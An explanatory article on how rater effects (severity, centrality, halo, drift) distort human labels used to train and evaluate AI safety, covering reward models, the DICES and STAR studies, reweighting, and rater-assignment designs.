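# How rater effects on training labels and AI safety evaluations are estimated and adjusted

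## Where human ratings are used and how raters differ

A rater effect is a pattern in ratings that comes from who gave them rather than from what was rated. Companies that build AI systems pay people to compare the systems' responses, label them safe or unsafe, and grade the results of attempts to misuse the systems. Some of these raters are stricter than others, and one may flag a joke about drugs as harmful when another would not. Developers use the ratings to train new models and to fill the safety tables they publish, so a difference between raters can look like a difference between AI systems. Estimating rater effects means working out how much of a score is due to the rater, and adjusting for them means removing that part where possible and sensible.

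Rater effects were studied long before AI. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, count them among the oldest results in measurement and cite work from 1920. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point to a long line of research in educational testing and explain why the problem may be worse for AI developers. Testing companies keep very large pools of trained, long-serving raters, and some studies find few large rater effects in those pools. AI developers often hire smaller pools for short projects, through crowdwork sites or data companies, so a few unusual raters can change the result.

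### Where ratings enter AI development

The training of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is well documented, and its method became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, which a language model learned to imitate. Demonstrations already reflect their writers' views of what a good answer is, although they are not ratings. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which scores any response. The language model was then trained on those scores through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out responses and shifts towards those that score well. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts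 and no human labels, so the raters' standards were applied to prompts that no rater had judged.

The usual reason for asking people to rank responses rather than write more good ones is that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as harmlessness or tone, which have no single correct version (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

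Raters also label responses. At OpenAI, they gave each response an overall grade from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Developers also train safety classifiers, models that sort text into safe and unsafe, on similar labels. *BeaverTails* is one public collection of such labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of automated graders (language models used as raters) gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the BeaverTails samples. The researchers project that a new team of human raters could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the labels, based on earlier findings that people disagree about safety more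 than models do.

In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to see what harm they can get out of it, and somebody has to grade the results. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses specialists, who develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and grade the "uplift" it gave them from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert has). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is roughly how the rubric describes a 3. A third gave it 0. If the other two scores are 3s, the third lowers the average from 3 to 2. Strictness alone shouldn't be assumed to explain the gap,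 because the experts graded different scenarios, which they had produced themselves, and the third may have got worse help.

### From a preference to a training signal

A preference is only a record that somebody liked response A better than response B. To train on it, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden number r, its reward, and that the rater's choice depends on the gap between the two rewards:

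P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. With a gap in A's favour, the rater picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2.

Nobody observes the score r, so the reward model has to produce it from the text. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices probable under the formula, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. If the model scores the chosen response one point below the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The loss would be 0.31 if the chosen response scored one point above. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. A ranking is split into all the pairs it contains, so nine responses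 make 36 pairs, all from the same person in the same sitting.

Liu and colleagues stress that only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a strict rater finds every response a point worse, both rewards fall by a point and the strictness cancels out. But a leaning towards one sort of response changes the gap. For example, if a rater dislikes refusals and many of the pairs about weapons set a refusal against a partial answer, the dislike turns into a lower reward for refusing, because the formula has no term for the rater.

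Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the ratings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group slightly less often, at 69.6%. Separate raters, hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. The choice of raters seems to matter little when one model is much better than another, but it can change the result when the two are close.

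### The main rater effects

Whether a difference between raters is a mistake depends on what the ratings should measure, such as breaches of a written policy or what the public finds unsafe. The names below describe patterns in the ratings without implying that they are errors.

*Severity* is a rater's constant tendency to judge items worse than other raters do, and a lenient rater has negative severity. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three raters reviewed 76 responses that an automated grader had labelled unsafe. One relabelled 5 as safe, another 7, and the third 15, so the share judged unsafe ranged from 80% to 93% depending on the rater. Leniency may not fully explain this difference. The rater who relabelled 15 as safe also marked 3 of 76 supposedly safe responses as unsafe, more than either of the others, and so may have had a different idea of what counts as unsafe.

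*Centrality* is the tendency to use the middle of the scale and avoid its ends. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If 1 means full instructions for making a poison and 7 means nothing harmful, this rater records a gap of two points where a colleague records six, and a dangerous system gets a middling score. The opposite tendency, extremity, widens the gaps. Instructions can also produce middling scores. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), raters scored responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and were told to put borderline cases in a middle, "suspicious" region. A large number of middling scores in such data may come from raters following their instructions.

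*Halo* means that one impression influences several scores. A rater who has just read a courteous, well-organised answer about medication may tick "no harmful advice" without checking the dose. Automated graders may also show halo, but the evidence is unsettled. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, first found at least as much halo in the models as in trained human raters, but found no credible excess once people and models used the same scoring instrument.

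*Random inconsistency* is variation in a rater's scores with no consistent direction. For example, the same person grades the same red-team transcript 2 on Monday and 3 on Thursday, but could just as easily have given the 3 first.

*Drift* is change in a rater's standards over time. A rater who spends a month reading violent threats may stop flagging the milder ones, and the system being tested will then seem to become safer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that strain from sustained distressing work could also shift preference labels, and they propose a way to test this. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less from ranking responses.

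A rater's severity can also depend on the topic, and then one number per rater is not enough. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video, and compared two of the people who reviewed its recordings. One reviewer was stricter than the other by 1.40 standard deviations on delays but by only 0.13 on the structure of the conversation, and they agreed on whether the video had frozen. The reviewer who was stricter on delays was more lenient in flagging critical failures. Zhang and Esposito think that reviewers disagree when they must judge a degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agree when they record an event. If that holds for safety work, raters should disagree less about whether a response "contains a working exploit" than about whether it "is too suggestive".

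Raters disagree about safety labels more on some topics than on others. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports how often three raters did not all agree about intent in conversations from HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests. The rate was 23 in 1,000 for hate speech, 43 in 1,000 for harassment, and 301 in 1,000 for non-violent crime. The cause can't be determined from these counts, because a high count could result from raters differing in how severely they judge fraud, for example, or from raters guessing.

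### Two equal systems with unequal scores

Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, and two raters score the systems' responses for safety from 1 to 7. The harsh rater gives every response a 4, and the lenient rater gives every response a 6. The lenient rater scores 80% of X's responses but only 20% of Y's.

X's average: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

Y's average: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

The raters account for the entire 1.2-point gap between the systems. The gap equals the 2-point difference between the raters multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the lenient rater's shares of the two systems' items. If each rater scored half of each system's items, both systems would average 5.0, even though the raters would still differ by 2 points. Uneven shares can also hide a real difference. If X were a full point worse and both raters scored it one point lower, X would average 4.6 and still score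 higher than Y.

This can happen without anyone intending it, if a team tests one system in spring and the other in autumn and a new rater joins in between. Something similar happened with the interviewing agent. Zhang and Esposito had scores for 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when the stricter reviewer joined and took about half of each batch, scoring on average 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. Between 9 May and 10 August the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After using the shared batches to estimate each reviewer's severity, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.48 standard deviations and that the change in reviewers had hidden 0.34 of this in the raw average (the figures are rounded).

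This preliminary working paper covers three reviewers, and its adjusted figure also reflects any change in the candidates, whose mix did shift over those months. The first reviewer's scores are more convincing evidence that the new reviewer had masked a rise in the scores. She scored every batch, and her scores, taken alone, need no adjustment for differences between reviewers. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 in the adjusted series and almost nothing in the raw one.

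### Errors that more ratings remove, and errors that they leave

To a first approximation,

rating = quality of the item − severity of the rater + noise

Averaging more ratings reduces the noise from raters' random inconsistency. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in an average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1, and in an average of 10,000 it is 0.01. The effect of rater severity on a system's average, however, depends on the share of the ratings each rater gave, not on the total number of ratings.

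If such noise is added to the example of X and Y, with the 80–20 split unchanged, it gives the gap between the systems a standard error of 0.14 with 100 ratings per system and 0.014 with 10,000. Collecting more ratings reduces the standard error, but the expected gap remains 1.2 when the true gap is zero.

Adding raters can reduce error that would remain if the same raters did more work, because the severities of many independently recruited raters tend to cancel out. A bias shared by the whole pool remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that in preference data, shifts in raters' judgement act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. They add that a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging, and the reward model learns it as though it were quality. Comparing raters with each other will not reveal such a shift when they all share it. If both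 of the interview reviewers had grown more generous by the same amount over the summer, their scores would look the same as if the agent had improved.

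## Deciding what the ratings should measure

The equation that splits a rating into the item's quality, the rater's severity and noise is useless until someone decides what "quality" means. A rater is strict only relative to a standard, and that standard depends on what the ratings should estimate (the target quantity).

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports labels for the same 350 chatbot conversations from in-house safety experts at Google and from a large crowd of raters. The experts' label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts' label was "unsafe" in 30%, and only the crowd's was in 4%, so the share of conversations labelled unsafe was 26 percentage points higher for the experts. Which figure to adjust depends on what the ratings should measure, and that can't be determined from the ratings themselves. If the target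 is the company's policy, the crowd's figure should be raised, but if it is the opinion of people like those in the crowd, the experts' figure should be lowered.

### The design of DICES

DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Its conversations have at most five turns, and in each, a person tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one part, DICES-350, all 123 raters lived in the United States and each rated all 350 conversations, which makes it a crossed design. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings. The other part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues.

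All raters in DICES-350 saw the same conversations, so if one rater flagged more of them than another, the reason can't be that the first rater saw worse conversations. That could be the reason in DICES-990, where raters didn't all see the same ones.

Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the overall label unsafe. One of the policy questions covered promoting brands and celebrities, so a rater who thought the chatbot had promoted a brand gave the same overall label as one who thought it had helped somebody plan an assault. DICES-990 asked 24 questions, which gave its raters more chances to say "yes", so the overall rates in the two parts aren't directly comparable.

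### One response under three targets

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

Suppose these raters had been applying a written policy against content that incites hatred towards a group. The reply would then have a correct label. If the policy's owners ruled that playing along with the remark is not incitement, the 61 raters who flagged it would be wrong, however reasonable their reaction; otherwise, the 35 would be wrong. When ratings are meant to measure whether a reply breaches the policy, a rater's severity and personal feelings about the subject are both error, and a developer can fairly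 remove them. The split is still evidence that the policy's wording doesn't settle the case.

Now suppose the target is the judgement of a defined population, such as American adults who use chatbots. The share of this pool that found the reply unsafe, 59%, is then at least a first estimate of the answer. Black raters flagged it much more often (70% of 23) than White raters did (36% of 25), and this difference is part of what the developer wants to measure. Subtracting each group's average severity would remove some of it. The population contains strict people, so a strict rater's ratings are not errors, but she can still distort a comparison if she rates more of one system's items than of another's. Errors under this target come from carelessness, misreading, or a pool whose make-up differs from the population's. The developer also has to choose between using the share of raters who flagged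 a conversation and using the majority vote, which would count this conversation the same as one that all 104 raters flagged.

The target could also be one user's preference, for instance in an assistant that learns how its owner likes to be spoken to. Other people's ratings are then only a first guess. A developer who assumes that a new user would call the reply unsafe, because 59% of the pool did, should expect to be wrong about four times in ten. The developer now wants to measure how the user differs from the average, and the error is the user's random inconsistency. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled choices can't capture differences between users, because it gives a response the same reward whoever the user is. Personal preference is also limited as a safety standard, since a user may approve of instructions for hurting somebody else.

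### Keeping disagreement or applying one policy

For safety labels, the usual dispute is whether ratings should measure compliance with a policy or the views of a population. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, studied the conversations on which the DICES experts and crowd disagreed, and they argue for keeping the disagreement. In their view, the experts know the institution's policies and the crowd knows the harms people meet in their own lives, so a crowd label that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily a mistake. They cite a study of Twitter images in which community members recognised gang-related objects that social work students trained on the subject had missed. They add that pushing raters towards consensus on a divisive topic does not make the labels more correct.

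One argument for a single policy standard is that it lets developers compare results across models. If a developer reports that a model broke its rules in 2% of tests, that figure is comparable with the next model's only if the rules stay the same. Some harms are also poorly suited to a vote. If a response contains a working method for making a nerve agent, it hardly matters that 70 of 104 people without chemistry training saw nothing wrong with it. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that a policy may rest on sensitive information that crowd workers can't see, and that policy experts are most valuable in such cases.

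A developer who treats every minority label as a perspective will also keep some mistakes, such as misclicks. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and poor items.

People still have to apply a policy. In DICES, one expert gave each label and a pool of five experts verified it. These experts came from the staff who write the guidelines for raters, so their agreement may show that the policy is clear, or only that colleagues overlook the same things.

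A defender of the single standard can answer that developers should take public opinion into account when they draft the policy, not when raters label each item. This seems right for most published safety rates, provided that the developer measures opinion at the drafting stage. A policy could also refer to opinion directly, by counting a joke as a breach if more than 30% of any large group of users find it demeaning. Applying that rule would require measuring how raters disagree about jokes, while a rule on nerve agents would need no such clause.

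### What the multilevel analysis supports

A developer who chooses a population as the target needs to know which groups within it judge differently. Homan and colleagues looked for such differences in both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, which in outline is

tendency to say "unsafe" = rater's own level + conversation's own level + effects of race, gender, age, education and round of data collection

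The levels for individual raters and conversations matter because ratings from one person are not independent. Without them, 350 ratings from one strict woman would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about women. The analysis is Bayesian, which means that the researchers combined weak prior assumptions with the data to estimate a range for each effect. If the model is right, each range has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

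The effects appear as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number above 1 means more "unsafe" ratings. The model is a probit, whose coefficients don't convert exactly into odds ratios, so the direction and range are more reliable than the exact size. In the version without interactions between traits, older raters called conversations unsafe less often (0.67 for the trend across age groups, range 0.61 to 0.74). One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficient and the discussion both support this direction. Compared with White raters, South Asian raters called conversations unsafe more often (3.08, range 2.17 to 4.39) and East Asian raters did so less often (0.53, range 0.36 to 0.77). The ranges for Black and Latine raters include 1.

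Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters only in combination with other traits. They base this on a second version of the model, which adds interactions. In that version, the coefficient for South Asian raters compares them with White raters only within the reference categories, such as men in the first round of data collection. A weak coefficient there doesn't contradict the clear overall difference between the two groups. However, the overall difference may partly be one between countries, because the first two rounds included raters in India and the model has no term for country.

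The evidence for particular combinations is uneven. East Asian women flagged less than their race and gender taken separately would predict (odds ratio 0.47, range 0.23 to 0.93). South Asian women may have flagged more than predicted, but the range, 0.87 to 2.83, includes no effect. Indigenous raters reacted more strongly than White raters as the experts' grade of harm rose. The model's estimate of their chance of saying "unsafe" was 20% for benign conversations and 53% for extreme ones, but there were only 10 Indigenous raters. For those among them without education beyond high school, the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.12, with a range from 0.79 to 15.71 that also includes no effect.

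### A Rasch analysis of DICES-350

A Rasch model of safety ratings puts conversations and raters on one scale. The log-odds that a rater flags a conversation depend on how unsafe it seems to raters in general and how severe that rater is. The unit is the logit, and an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted such a model to 100 DICES conversations and five randomly chosen raters. The strictest and most lenient raters were 2.49 logits apart. The researchers caution that such gaps may reflect legitimate differences in how people interpret harm rather than error.

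Largely the same group presented an analysis of all of DICES-350 at a conference in October 2025. Asian raters flagged a problem in 39.1% of their ratings, White raters in 28.7%, and all other raters together in 33.9%. In the group's model, the coefficient for White against Asian raters is β = −1.05 (standard error 0.47). A White rater's odds of flagging a problem are therefore about a third of an Asian rater's, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.14 to 0.88.

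The comparison uses 21 Asian and 25 White raters. The standard error is so large because 350 ratings from one person provide little information about other people of the same race. The researchers also merged Black, Latine and multiracial raters into one group after exploring the data. Homan and colleagues found that South Asian and East Asian raters leaned in opposite directions, so the Asian group's rate depends on how many of each the researchers happened to recruit.

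The coefficient of −1.05 has a narrower meaning than the two percentages suggest, because the model lets the effect of race vary by topic and this coefficient applies only to the baseline topic, gender and sexuality. It is also one of 21 coefficients that involve race or gender, since the model includes three racial groups, two genders and seven topics. If no groups differed, about one of the 21 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researchers report two, this one at p = 0.025 and an interaction at p = 0.013. Neither would be significant after a standard correction for 21 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0024.

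The published fit statistics don't match 36,400 ratings either. AIC and BIC both score a model's fit with a penalty for its number of parameters, k, and the BIC penalty also depends on the number of ratings, n:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

BIC − AIC = k (ln n − 2)

Here L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed ratings. The reported AIC is 9,716.9 and the BIC is 9,933.2, a difference of 216.3. With n = 36,400, k would have to be 25.4, but the number of parameters must be a whole number. The published formula implies 30 parameters (28 coefficients and two variances), and k = 30 gives an n of almost exactly 10,000. The size of the AIC also suggests a sample of about 10,000. Predicting the overall flag rate every time would give an AIC of about 46,000 on the full data and about 13,000 on 10,000 ratings, so 9,717 is believable for 10,000 ratings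 but would be astonishingly low for 36,400. The researchers probably fitted the model to a subsample that the paper doesn't mention. A random subsample wouldn't bias the coefficient, but the model would rest on far fewer ratings than the paper reports.

They also simulated teams of raters and report that "reliability" rose from 62.2% with 3 raters to 70.3% with 10. In psychometrics, reliability usually means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. On that definition, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that going from 3 raters to 10 would raise reliability from 62% to about 85%. The simulation's figure seems to be some form of agreement between raters, not corrected for chance. Two people who each flagged a third of the conversations at random would agree on 56% of them, which makes 62.2% less impressive. Agreement also doesn't show whether a team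 is right under any of the three targets. The larger teams were also more diverse, so the simulation can't show that diversity itself raised the figure.

The two percentages remain a fair description of these 46 people. As evidence about Asian and White Americans in general, the study is weak.

### Reweighting raters to a population

DICES-350 aimed for rater groups of similar size, which is useful for comparing them but doesn't match any real population. To correct the mix, the developer multiplies the fraction of each group that flagged the response by that group's share of the target population, then adds the results. Weighting each rater by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the rater pool is equivalent.

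We can return to the lynching conversation and assume that 60% of the chatbot's users are White, 12% are Black and 28% belong to other groups. These shares are invented, but the counts follow from Homan and colleagues' published figures.

| Group | Raters | Called it unsafe | Share of pool | Share of users | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 9 (36%) | 24% | 60% | 2.50 |
| Black | 23 | 16 (70%) | 22% | 12% | 0.54 |
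| All others | 56 | 36 (64%) | 54% | 28% | 0.52 |

Reweighted share = 0.60 × 36% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.28 × 64% ≈ 48%

The raw figure was 59% and the new one is 48%, so the reply no longer has a majority against it. But the new figure depends heavily on 25 White raters, each of whom now counts as two and a half raters. The 104 raters give about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones would, and the standard error is about 6 points. The true share among these users could well be above or below one half, so a developer should report the 48% with its standard error rather than relabel the conversation as safe.

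Reweighting by race also doesn't correct other imbalances. Nearly half of the pool (49 of 104) belonged to Generation Z, and younger raters flag more. Weighting by race and age together would correct for this, but it would split the pool into cells of a few people each. The raters were also paid contractors who agreed to read offensive conversations, and no weighting can make them a random sample of users.

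### Why group averages are poor stand-ins for individuals

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of safety ratings for text-to-image models across 1,000 prompts, calls demographics a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints. That may be true when the aim is to include a range of views in a rater pool, but a rater's group doesn't necessarily reveal how that rater judges.

Homan and colleagues chose the lynching conversation to illustrate a racial difference, so it should be a favourable case for predicting ratings from race. Of its 48 Black and White raters, 25 called it unsafe. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone gets 23 wrong, and guessing "unsafe" for the Black raters and "not unsafe" for the White raters still gets 16 wrong. Across all of DICES-350, knowing a rater's group doesn't improve the guess, because the group rates of 39.1% and 28.7% are both below half and the best guess for any single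 rating is "no flag" in either group.

The multilevel analysis also suggests that demographics don't explain most of the differences between raters. The spread between individual raters, on the scale used in the paper's table, was 2.33 with no demographic information in the model, 2.46 with it and 2.25 with the interactions added. It would have dropped sharply if demographics explained most of the differences. Individual raters' scores don't closely follow the overall average either. *Annotation alignment* (2024), which compares language models with 112 DICES-350 raters, reports that the median rater's scores correlate at only 0.51 with the average of all the raters. Some of that gap will be random inconsistency, which no information about the rater could predict.

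Adjusting individuals by their group's average can therefore make things worse. Asian raters in DICES-350 had a flag rate about 6 percentage points higher than the whole pool's. An Asian rater who flags 20% of the conversations is much more lenient than the pool, and subtracting the group's 6 points would treat him as even more lenient. His own 350 ratings are enough to estimate his flag rate on this kind of material to within a few points, so there is no reason to guess it from his race. Because individuals can differ from their group's average, a developer who matches red-team graders to a topic by demographic group also can't count on one or two of them to represent the group's view.

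## Assigning raters and choosing how many

After deciding what the ratings should measure, a developer must choose who rates which items. In the earlier example, two equally good systems, X and Y, scored 1.2 points apart because the work was split unevenly among the raters. Correcting such a gap afterwards requires an estimate of each rater's severity, and some assignments make that estimate impossible.

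### Five ways to divide the work

Suppose four raters, A to D, judge the responses of X and Y to four prompts. The table shows who rates each response under five designs.

| Prompt | System | Crossed | Batched by system | Batched by prompt | Random | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | A B C D | A B | A B | A C | A B |
| 1 | Y | A B C D | C D | A B | B D | A B |
| 2 | X | A B C D | A B | A B | A B | B C |
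| 2 | Y | A B C D | C D | A B | C D | B C |
| 3 | X | A B C D | A B | C D | A D | C D |
| 3 | Y | A B C D | C D | C D | B D | C D |
| 4 | X | A B C D | A B | C D | B C | D A |
| 4 | Y | A B C D | C D | C D | A C | D A |

The crossed design uses 32 ratings. Each of the others uses 16, four from each rater. Suppose rater A scores every response one point lower than the other three raters do, and the systems are equally good.

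If the developer batches by system, A gives four of X's eight ratings and none of Y's, so X averages half a point lower than Y. The developer could tell from the ratings that A is harsher than B, because the two rated the same responses, but not how either compares with C and D, who never saw X. Statisticians call rater and system confounded in this case, meaning that the data can't separate their effects. A team that hires new raters for each model release ends up with this design.

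With random assignment, the confounding depends on chance. In the draw shown here, A gives three of X's ratings and one of Y's, and X averages a quarter of a point lower. Another draw could favour X. Random assignment therefore turns rater severity into extra noise, which shrinks as the number of items grows and A's shares of X's and Y's ratings even out. The noise is tolerable with thousands of items but risky with a few dozen.

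Under the crossed, prompt-batched and linked designs, rater A gives a quarter of each system's ratings, so both averages fall by a quarter of a point and the gap between them stays at zero.

Batching by prompt still has a weakness. If A and B average 3 on their prompts while C and D average 5 on theirs, the first pair may be harsher, or their prompts may have drawn worse responses. The linked design solves this through linkage, an overlap between raters' items that puts their severities on one scale. A and C never rate the same response, but B shares prompt 1 with A and prompt 2 with C, so

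severity of A − severity of C ≈ (B's score − A's score on prompt 1) + (C's score − B's score on prompt 2)

Each step in a chain of comparisons between raters adds noise. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1 and each pair shares 20 responses, a direct comparison of two raters has a standard error of 0.32, and a comparison through one intermediary has a standard error of 0.45. Long chains therefore give imprecise estimates, and a developer should have several overlaps between raters rather than a single chain. When staff change, overlap between departing and new raters also matters.

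Two sets of translation ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrate the difference. In both, professional translators rated the output of machine translation systems, with three raters per document. For English to German, seven raters rotated through seven sets of documents (raters A, B and C took the first set, B, C and D the second, and so on), so shared documents link all seven raters. For English to Chinese, three raters took half of the documents and three others took the rest. All six rated every system, so the systems can still be compared, but comparing severity across the two teams requires assuming that the two halves are equally difficult.

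Crossed designs avoid these problems but take a lot of raters' time. *Response drift across frontier large language models*, a 2026 study of ten language models, had 47 people each rate every model's answer to 62 questions. The 29,140 ratings let the researchers separate the effects of person, model and question, but they took about 60 hours per person, or some 2,800 hours in all. The median participant took 30 days, long enough for their standards to drift. Adding more raters still wouldn't show how the models would do on questions other than these 62.

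### Showing every rater all the systems

Batching by system is the design to avoid. Riley and colleagues measured the further benefit of having one rater rate all the systems' translations of the same document. They simulated many small studies by drawing subsets of their nearly 140,000 ratings, and calculated how often a repeated study would agree with the original. A repeat counted as agreeing only if it put every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the original in the same order.

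Giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this probability for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment. An intermediate scheme, which gave each rater equal numbers of translations from every system but of different documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less. With equal numbers, a rater who is harsh about everything lowers every system's scores by about the same amount. When the same rater also scores every system on the same document, this holds even for a rater who is harsh about particular kinds of text, such as legal texts.

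Red-team conversations rarely allow the closer match, because an attacker's second message depends on how the system answered the first, so transcripts differ between systems. For each kind of attack, a developer can still give each grader the same number of transcripts from every system.

The evidence on how to divide the work among raters is less clear. Riley and colleagues recommend giving every rater an equal share, but only the German data support this. The Chinese studies were more repeatable when a few raters did most of the work. The Chinese raters disagreed more than the German raters about single documents but agreed more about the overall ranking, so the ranking would have been much the same whichever rater did most of the work. A repeatable study can still be inaccurate, because if one person does all the rating, that person's bias may recur each time the study is repeated. An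 equal share is the safer choice unless the developer already knows that the raters agree on how the systems rank.

Raters should also not know which system they are judging. A rater who expects the new model to be safer may judge its ambiguous answers leniently. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, follows the usual convention of labelling outputs only "Translation A" and "Translation B" and randomising their order for each item. Random order spreads the effects of fatigue, drift and any preference for the first answer evenly across the systems. It also spreads contrast effects but doesn't remove them, so a mild insult may still look harmless after a violent threat. Blinding is imperfect when raters can recognise a system by its style of refusal.

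The same plan puts 5 to 10 translations of known quality in each session to identify unreliable raters. Those translations also act as links if every rater judges the same set. Some of the shared items should be borderline, because strict and lenient raters give obvious cases the same score, which makes those cases poor links.

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used several of these precautions. Two of four raters scored each consultation without knowing whether an AI or a human had conducted it, and the researchers fixed the assignments in advance to give each rater a balanced mix of both. One rater scored only Chinese-language consultations. That rater's severity should largely cancel in comparisons of AI with humans, but it could raise or lower all the Chinese scores relative to the English ones.

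### Matching raters to the subject in STAR

Balanced assignment treats raters as interchangeable, which makes little sense if some of them know more about the harm they are rating. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) matched raters to the subject in a large red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed model, each trying to make it break one rule of a safety policy. Medical professionals rated the conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When an attacker tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group, such as Black women, the raters normally belonged to that group.

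Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third rater, matched in the same way, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

To measure the effect of matching raters to the targeted group, Weidinger and colleagues deliberately gave some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to raters outside that group. Members of the targeted group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table. The table's figure is more plausible, because a 15-point gap over what were probably thousands of ratings should give a p-value far below the reported 0.01. However, the table also lists 41% for outsiders on each of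 the two rules, which can't average to 39%. The difference between members and outsiders is clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%, p = 0.37).

Members of the group more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to flag a model that did not object to a user's offensive remark. So the two groups differed in what they counted as a breach as well as in severity. Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, and the rest of the comparison relies on the conversations each group rated being similar.

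Matching attackers to the group they attacked had no such effect. Members of the group made half of the attacks on it, and their success rate didn't differ significantly from that of outsiders.

The evidence for arbitration is mostly qualitative. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of simply picking a side, and that the explanations revealed gaps in the instructions, such as whether a fictional story can break the rule. However, the trigger for arbitration can miss disagreements about whether the model broke the rule, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart. A developer who reports a yes-or-no breach rate would do better to arbitrate all such disagreements.

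Matching also creates a confound. If Black women rate the attacks on Black women and White men rate the attacks on White men, a difference between the two breach rates may come from the model or from the raters. Weidinger and colleagues report that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-White women. This pattern may well be real, but mostly matched ratings can't establish it. To separate the two effects, the developer can have raters from every group judge a shared subset of conversations about every group, and use matched raters for the rest.

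### What a thousand ratings from ten people are worth

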